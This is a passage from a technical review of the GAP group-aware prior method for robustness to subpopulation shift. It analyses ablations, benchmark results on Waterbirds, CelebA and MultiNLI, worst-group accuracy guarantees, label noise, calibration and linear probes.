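Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A layer refitted at a given ratio performed about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two worst-group accuracies, averaged over the ratios, was 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments (a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments), 0.74 on CelebA, and 0.80 on MultiNLI. The evidence for CelebA is weaker because its individual coefficients range from 0.35 to 0.93 and each is calculated from only a few points.

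This fits GAP's results on the image benchmarks. The Waterbirds validation data already provides much of the balance between groups, whereas CelebA's validation set is as imbalanced as its training set, so the balance has to come from the weights in the context distribution.

MultiNLI is an exception. In the experiment by Hill and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. To explain this, they cite Qiao and colleagues (2025), who found that the best mix for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share. GAP's last-layer setting, $\gamma = 2$, instead puts about 90 percent of the context weight on the two smallest groups, the entailment and neutral pairs that contain a negation. That may be why it trails DFR on MultiNLI, although the gap is small. But it would not explain why the full-network version reaches 77.8 with an even more extreme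 $\gamma = 4$. That version more likely gains because the features need to change, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that rebalancing the last layer does little for attribute shifts.

### What the perturbation adds

To test the effect of the worst-case perturbation, Rudner and colleagues set $\rho$ to zero in the last-layer version and kept the other settings the same. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.2 to 83.2 percent, while average accuracy rose from 91.7 to 94.1 percent. Worst-group accuracy barely changed on the other two benchmarks, falling from 93.2 to 92.7 percent on Waterbirds and from 74.3 to 74.0 percent on MultiNLI.

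The seven-point difference on CelebA probably overstates the value of the perturbation, because the other settings were carried over from the version that uses it. DFR has no perturbation and still reaches 88.3 percent. A fairer test would retune $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and the learning rate with $\rho = 0$.

Another finding by Hill and colleagues suggests why the perturbation has such a strong effect on CelebA. Two common ways to balance groups are to give examples from rare groups more weight and to discard examples from common groups until all groups are the same size. On CelebA, discarding worked consistently better for last-layer retraining. DFR discards examples, while GAP with $\rho = 0$ only reweights them. A layer with thousands of parameters can probably fit most of the blond men in the validation set, after which extra weight on them has little effect. The perturbation requires a larger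 margin, so the extra weight continues to affect training for longer. If so, the perturbation mainly repairs a weakness of reweighting, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

However, a large margin does not guarantee accuracy on new data. Hill and colleagues at first suspected that last-layer retraining works by finding a classifier with large margins, but they found that a group's smallest margin on the held-out data poorly predicted its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA.

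### How much weight a rare group needs

The second ablation varied $\gamma$ on Waterbirds, again with only the last layer. Rudner and colleagues concluded that weighting rare groups beyond the balanced setting, $\gamma = 1$, helps. The group sizes suggest a simpler explanation. The validation set has about 467 images in each landbird group and 133 in each waterbird group, so $\gamma$ can only shift weight from landbirds to waterbirds and cannot favour waterbirds on land over waterbirds on water.

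The ordinary data loss uses the same validation images without reweighting, and only 22 percent of them show waterbirds. With $\lambda = 1$ and each loss averaged over its examples, the two losses count equally, so the waterbirds' share of the total weight is the average of 22 percent and their share of the context distribution. The middle columns below follow from this calculation, with $\gamma$ setting the weight of each image.

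| $\gamma$ | Waterbirds' share of context weight | Waterbirds' share of total weight | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 90.8 ± 0.6 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 93.1 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.3 |
| 4 | 98% | 60% | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.2 |

So the setting called balanced leaves waterbirds underweighted in the full objective, and $\gamma = 2$ gives the classes equal weight. Accuracy at $\gamma = 2$ is close to DFR's 92.9. Raising $\gamma$ to 4 adds 0.1 points, which is well within the error, particularly as the first two rows come from three trials each. The ablation shows that balancing the classes helps, but gives little reason to weight waterbirds more heavily than that.

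There are cases in which a rare class does need more than balancing weight. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that makes a refitted last layer equally accurate on two classes. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rare class, $\pi_-$ the share of the common one, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of refitting examples. Each rare example should then weigh

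$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

times as much as a common one. (This $\tilde\rho$ has nothing to do with GAP's perturbation size.) The first term is the balancing weight. If the rare class makes up a fifth of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, then $\pi_+ = \delta = 0.2$, and

$$\tilde\rho = 4 + 3 \cdot \frac{0.2}{0.4 - 0.2} = 7 .$$

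The formula simplifies to $(2\pi_- - \delta)/(2\pi_+ - \delta)$, which is the ratio of the class counts after subtracting half the number of features from each. With 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and 200 features, the subtraction leaves 700 and 100, a ratio of 7. Fitting the layer in effect uses up 100 examples from each class, which is half of the rare class but only an eighth of the common one.

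The derivation assumes a squared-error loss, two classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions with the same spherical spread, and numbers of features and examples that grow without limit at a fixed ratio. It also requires $\delta$ to be below 1 and below $2\pi_+$. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, no finite weight makes the two classes equally accurate. To prove that $\tilde\rho$ minimizes the worse of the two error rates, Stromberg and colleagues also assume that adding weight to a class always lowers its error and raises the other's.

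Whether GAP meets these conditions depends on the size of the refitted layer. Rudner and colleagues describe it as "a few hundred parameters", but ResNet-50 normally passes 2,048 features to its last layer, which gives 4,096 weights for two classes. BERT passes 768 features, which gives 2,304 weights for MultiNLI's three classes. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports 4,096 trainable parameters for a robust classifier on another version of ResNet-50.

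On Waterbirds, 85 percent of the validation set is 1,019 images, so there are two features per example and the formula does not apply. On CelebA there are about 16,900 images and $\delta$ is 0.12. The formula covers blond people, who make up 15 percent of the data, but not blond men treated as the rare class, because twice their share is below 0.02 and so smaller than $\delta$.

But the raw number of features may be the wrong number to use in the formula. In their experiments, Stromberg and colleagues counted only the directions needed to capture 99 percent of the variation in the features. For recognizing straight hair in CelebA, there were three. With 20 refitting examples, the formula then raises the weight on the rarer class from 3.8 to 5.3, and the higher weight gave a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 examples, the correction almost vanishes. If three directions also suffice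 for hair colour, the formula gives blond men in GAP's refitting set a weight only one percent above balance. The theory therefore either does not apply to GAP's settings or implies weights very close to balance, and it does not support weights as extreme as $\gamma = 4$.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Independent reruns of GAP are hard to find. Wang and colleagues cite it as related work but do not include it in their comparison, and Park and colleagues do not include it in their main results. Readers can therefore only compare its published figures with newer ones. Park and colleagues' method, SCER, penalizes a classifier for relying on feature differences between attributes within a class. Wang and colleagues' method, ProME, saves several versions of a network during training, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the best version.

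| Method | Waterbirds worst | CelebA worst | MultiNLI worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive data expansion (2023) | 90.3 | 91.0 | 65.8 |
| GAP all layers (2024) | 93.8 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| SCER (2025) | 91.2 | 91.4 | 76.8 |
| ProME (2026) | 93.1 | 89.3 | — |

GAP has the highest figure on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and trails by 1.2 points on CelebA, a difference of about two photographs of blond men. But these numbers come from different training protocols, which can matter more than the choice of method. Rudner and colleagues list Group DRO at 91.4 percent on Waterbirds, while Park and colleagues list it at 78.6, a figure taken from the standardized benchmark of Yang and colleagues. For ERM on CelebA, Rudner and colleagues have the lower figure, 46.9 percent against 62.6. Leads of one or two points across papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

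Results for last-layer retraining on MultiNLI vary even more. In the 2024 table, DFR beats ERM by almost nine points. *UNMASK* (2026) reports results on the smaller development set, where the hardest group has only 87 sentence pairs and one pair is worth 1.1 points. With BERT, ERM reached 62.1 percent on the worst group and DFR only 37.9, while a fine-tuned variant of DFR reached 68.6 and SCER 73.9. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a later and better model of the same type, raised ERM to 71.3 percent and DFR to 70.9, so the two did about equally well.

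## What the method offers for reliability when data shift

Worst-group accuracy is useful for more than ranking methods. If only the proportions of the groups change, a model's expected accuracy cannot fall below it, whatever the new proportions are. To prove this, let $a_g$ be the probability that the model classifies a random example from group $g$ correctly. The data in use are a mixture of the groups with weights $\beta_g$, so

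$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_g \beta_g\, a_g \;\ge\; \sum_g \beta_g \min_h a_h = \min_h a_h .$$

The inequality replaces every group's accuracy with the lowest one, and the last step holds because the weights sum to one. Accuracy falls to this floor under the least favourable mix, in which every example comes from the worst group. On the CelebA photographs, the floor is 46.9 percent for ERM and 90.2 percent for GAP.

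The guarantee holds for any fixed classifier, so a training method can help only by raising the guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee also applies to true accuracies, which researchers have to estimate. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so the estimate for that group is uncertain by a few percentage points.

Other measures of quality have no such floor. Yang and colleagues note that worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, the share of a class's members that a model finds. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Across the models in their benchmark, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision. Precision also depends on the mix of classes. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 percent of every group. If 15 percent of people are blond, 61 percent of its "blond" predictions are correct. If 2 percent are blond, only 16 percent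 are correct, even though its accuracy on each group is the same.

### Changes inside a group

The proof treats each $p_g$ as fixed. In an invented example, a network scores 90.2 percent on blond men, averaging 99 percent on the half photographed in good light and 81.4 percent on the half photographed in poor light. If all the photographs of blond men in deployment are poorly lit, accuracy on them is 81.4 percent, 8.8 points below the supposed floor, and the group labels would not reveal the change.

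A hidden subgroup can have a much higher error rate than the group it belongs to, especially if it is small. If a group has error rate $e$ and the subgroup makes up a share $s$ of it, the subgroup's error rate is at most $e/s$, because the subgroup cannot have more errors than the whole group. With $e$ at 9.8 percent, this limit is 19.6 percent for a subgroup that makes up half the group and 98 percent for one that makes up a tenth.

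Treating the two halves as separate groups restores the guarantee, with a floor of 81.4 percent. But each half would contain only 90 test photographs, so the lower accuracy would be measured less precisely, with a standard error of about four points. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting. If every photograph were its own group, the floor would be zero for any network that makes a single mistake.

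### Choosing the right groups

Dividing the data by an attribute that has little to do with the model's errors can be worse than doing nothing. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real case in which a chest X-ray model was less accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex had not helped. The model was relying on chest drains and electrocardiogram wires, which appeared in different proportions in men's and women's images.

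Alloula and colleagues reproduced this structure in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. One attribute was spuriously correlated with the label in training and independent of it in testing. The correlation held for 95 percent of the examples with one value of a second attribute and 80 percent of those with the other value. In the X-rays, the spurious attribute was a pacemaker and the second attribute was the patient's sex. They trained 306 models, using ERM and four methods that rely on groups, and varied only how they defined the groups.

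The table shows accuracy on the value of the second attribute where accuracy is lower, averaged over Group DRO and a method that samples all groups equally often.

| Groups used in training | Lowest accuracy | Gap between the two values |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
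| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The accuracies have standard deviations of around two points, so the first four rows are practically tied. One clear result is that grouping by pacemaker helped the worse-off sex most. Across all four methods and datasets, grouping by the second attribute alone lowered overall performance below ERM's in 10 of 16 experiments.

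The spurious correlation holds for at least 80 percent of the examples at each value of the second attribute, so reweighting the two values cannot bring that share below 80 percent. Weighting by the spurious attribute and the label can lower it to 50 percent. Alloula and colleagues found that models did better the closer a grouping could bring the training mix to the test mix, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. They did not test GAP, but its context distribution is also a reweighting of labelled groups, so the same limit applies to it.

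They also found that splitting every group at random into two made no significant difference. This result carries over to GAP only if all the groups are split the same way. If $\gamma$ sets the weight of each image, splitting just one group in half multiplies its total weight by $2^\gamma$. On CelebA with $\gamma = 1.5$, splitting the non-blond women this way would raise their share of the context distribution from 9 to 23 percent.

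### Wrong group labels

Even the right groups are of limited use if the attribute labels are wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, flipped a random share of these labels before last-layer retraining. They refitted the layer on half of the validation set and tuned it on the other half, where the labels stayed correct. The table gives worst-group accuracy when they balanced the groups by discarding examples, as DFR does. The last column gives the accuracy for refitting without balancing, which does not use the attribute labels.

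| Benchmark | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | No balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 87.4 |
| CelebA | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 44.3 |
| MultiNLI | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.4 |

Giving rare groups more weight instead of discarding examples led to similar losses. Stromberg and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with symmetric groups, both approaches get steadily worse as the error rate rises and do no better than ERM when it reaches 50 percent.

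Small error rates matter because they fill the rare group with members of a common one. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. If 5 percent of the gender labels are wrong, about 144 women are labeled as men and 9 men as women, so only 55 percent of the group labeled "blond men" are men. At 20 percent, only a fifth are men. GAP puts most of its context weight on this group at $\gamma = 1.5$, so much of that weight would go to photographs of women. Waterbirds does not have this problem because its validation backgrounds are balanced.

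The MultiNLI losses matter less in practice because a program can check a sentence for negation words without error. Labeling errors are a greater concern when people have to judge the attribute, and Stromberg and colleagues cite a study that found error rates of up to 40 percent in human labels of images.

Their alternative needs no attribute labels for refitting, though it still uses correct group labels for tuning. It first fits a linear classifier with an L1 penalty heavy enough that the classifier learns mainly the spurious feature. It then gives more weight to the examples this classifier gets wrong, much as *Just Train Twice* does. This scored 83.5 percent on CelebA, lower than balancing scored with correct labels but higher than it scored with 10 percent of the labels wrong.

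Mistakes in the test labels also distort the worst-group accuracy. If half of the people labeled as blond men are women, and the network correctly classifies 80 percent of the men and 95 percent of the women, the group's measured accuracy is 87.5 percent.

### Groups missing from the data

A group that nobody has measured can have any accuracy at all, including zero. If such groups make up a share $\eta$ of the data in use, the guarantee weakens to

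$$\text{accuracy in use} \ge (1 - \eta)\, \min_g a_g ,$$

where the minimum runs over the measured groups. With a floor of 90.2 percent and a tenth of the data from new groups, accuracy could fall to 81.2 percent.

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to benchmark 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including some with attributes that never occur in training. They balanced the training of the feature extractor and the final classifier separately, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of ERM. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over the datasets in which each type of shift dominates.

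| Type of shift | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class shift | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute shift | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Full-network GAP has somewhat improved robustness to attribute shift in MultiNLI, but it handles unseen attributes less well because its context distribution needs labelled examples from every group it is meant to protect.

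A team without any group labels can still choose its settings sensibly. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on the worst class, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than if they had stopped at the best possible point. When they stopped at the highest overall accuracy, it was 15 points lower. However, the team cannot determine worst-group accuracy from worst-class accuracy.

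### Knowing when a prediction may be wrong

An accuracy floor of 90 percent still allows up to one prediction in ten to be wrong. To identify likely errors, a model needs useful estimates of its own uncertainty. One test of these estimates is calibration, which means that about 80 percent of the predictions made with 80 percent confidence should be right.

The main results in *Mind the GAP* cover accuracy but not calibration. There is reason to expect poor calibration, because a network trained with the classes weighted equally learns probabilities that suit an evenly mixed population. If a photograph carries no information about hair colour and 15 percent of the population is blond, the right probability of "blond" is 15 percent, but the network would give 50 percent. Anyone who knows the true mix can correct for this, but under subpopulation shift nobody knows it in advance. Calibration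 has no counterpart to the accuracy floor, because the right probability changes with the mix of classes unless the input fully determines the class.

Rudner and colleagues present full Bayesian inference as a next step and expect it to improve both generalization and uncertainty estimates. GAP finds one parameter setting, whereas full inference would average the predictions of many plausible settings, and disagreement among those predictions would indicate uncertainty.

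The unresolved points in the Bayesian derivation would then matter more, because the width of the posterior depends on $\lambda$ and on whether the same examples are counted twice. In the coin example, counting the three tosses twice shrinks the posterior's standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.12 without any new evidence, and a network that counted its examples twice would be overconfident in the same way.

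The best evidence that priors of this kind can improve uncertainty estimates comes from the older FS-EB method, which favours uncertain predictions at its context points. In 2023, Rudner and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and took context points from the related set CIFAR-100. They then tested the classifier on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The probability that it was less certain about a random house-number photograph than about a random CIFAR-10 photograph rose from 93.0 percent with ordinary MAP training to 99.4 percent with FS-EB.

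A second test, with a classifier of clothing images, gave 94.9 and 99.9 percent. This result is harder to interpret because the unfamiliar images are described as Japanese characters in the text but as digits in the table. The context points were also Japanese characters, so if the text is right, the network had already been trained to be uncertain about that kind of image.

MAP training and FS-EB both reached 96.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they started from a pretrained network. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3.2 percent with MAP training and 1.3 percent with FS-EB. On blurred and noisy versions of the images, a change inside the groups, FS-EB was about as accurate as MAP training but better at picking out the predictions to hand over to a person.

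None of this necessarily applies to GAP, because its prior favors correct predictions with a wide margin and so pushes the model towards confidence on its context points.

### Drug discovery and other priors

Most of Rudner's related priors resemble FS-EB more than GAP. *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (Klarner, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) covers the task of predicting which molecules block malaria parasites in the liver, using data on 849 active and 7,301 inactive molecules. Chemists usually want predictions for molecules unlike those already tested, so the prior favoured uncertainty on unfamiliar molecules, with context points drawn from a set of two million drug-like compounds. Unlike GAP, the method approximates a whole posterior.

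The test measured how often a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, where guessing gives 0.5. When the test molecules were chosen to be as different as possible from the training molecules, the method scored 0.606 and the best competitor 0.589. The lead was wider with a second way of encoding the molecules, at 0.603 against 0.571. With a random split, the method scored 0.708 and the best competitor 0.720. The prior helped most under strong shift, although all the scores under that shift were low. The method's probability estimates were better than every competitor's when the test molecules differed in weight from the training molecules, but not consistently better under the other splits.

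Group DRO did worse than most other techniques in this study. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers changes in the proportions of known groups but not the appearance of a new kind of molecule.

Rudner's priors for fine-tuning pretrained models and for hospital data also favour uncertainty. GAP differs from these methods in that it uses true labels and is designed for accuracy.

### Linear probes and newer models

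The largest language model in the GAP experiments is BERT, from 2018, and applications of group-aware priors to today's large language models are hard to find. In principle, the last-layer version could run on any model whose internal features are accessible, as a linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to the features of a fixed network).

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, identified a weakness of linear probes that bears on GAP. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, equally informative, has a standard deviation of 1. To have the same effect on the prediction, the first needs a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1. The L2 penalty is a hundred times smaller for the first, so the probe relies more on that feature. If the high-variance feature is a photograph's background, the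 probe relies on the spurious correlation.

Removing the L2 penalty does not solve the problem. When some weight vector classifies all the training examples correctly, gradient descent moves towards the classifier with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights, which introduces the same bias as the penalty. GAP's last-layer version has no L2 penalty, and this probably happens when it is trained on Waterbirds.

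Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and it needs no group labels. For a probe trained with balanced classes, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature may not have high variance. It also improved DFR on Waterbirds, though not significantly on the other two benchmarks.

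The extra margin that GAP's perturbation requires is proportional to the length of the feature vector, and whitening changes that length. If the two methods were combined, a value of $\rho$ tuned on the original features would therefore no longer have the same effect. Holstege and colleagues' main experiments use ResNet-50 and BERT, the same networks as the GAP experiments, but do not include GAP.
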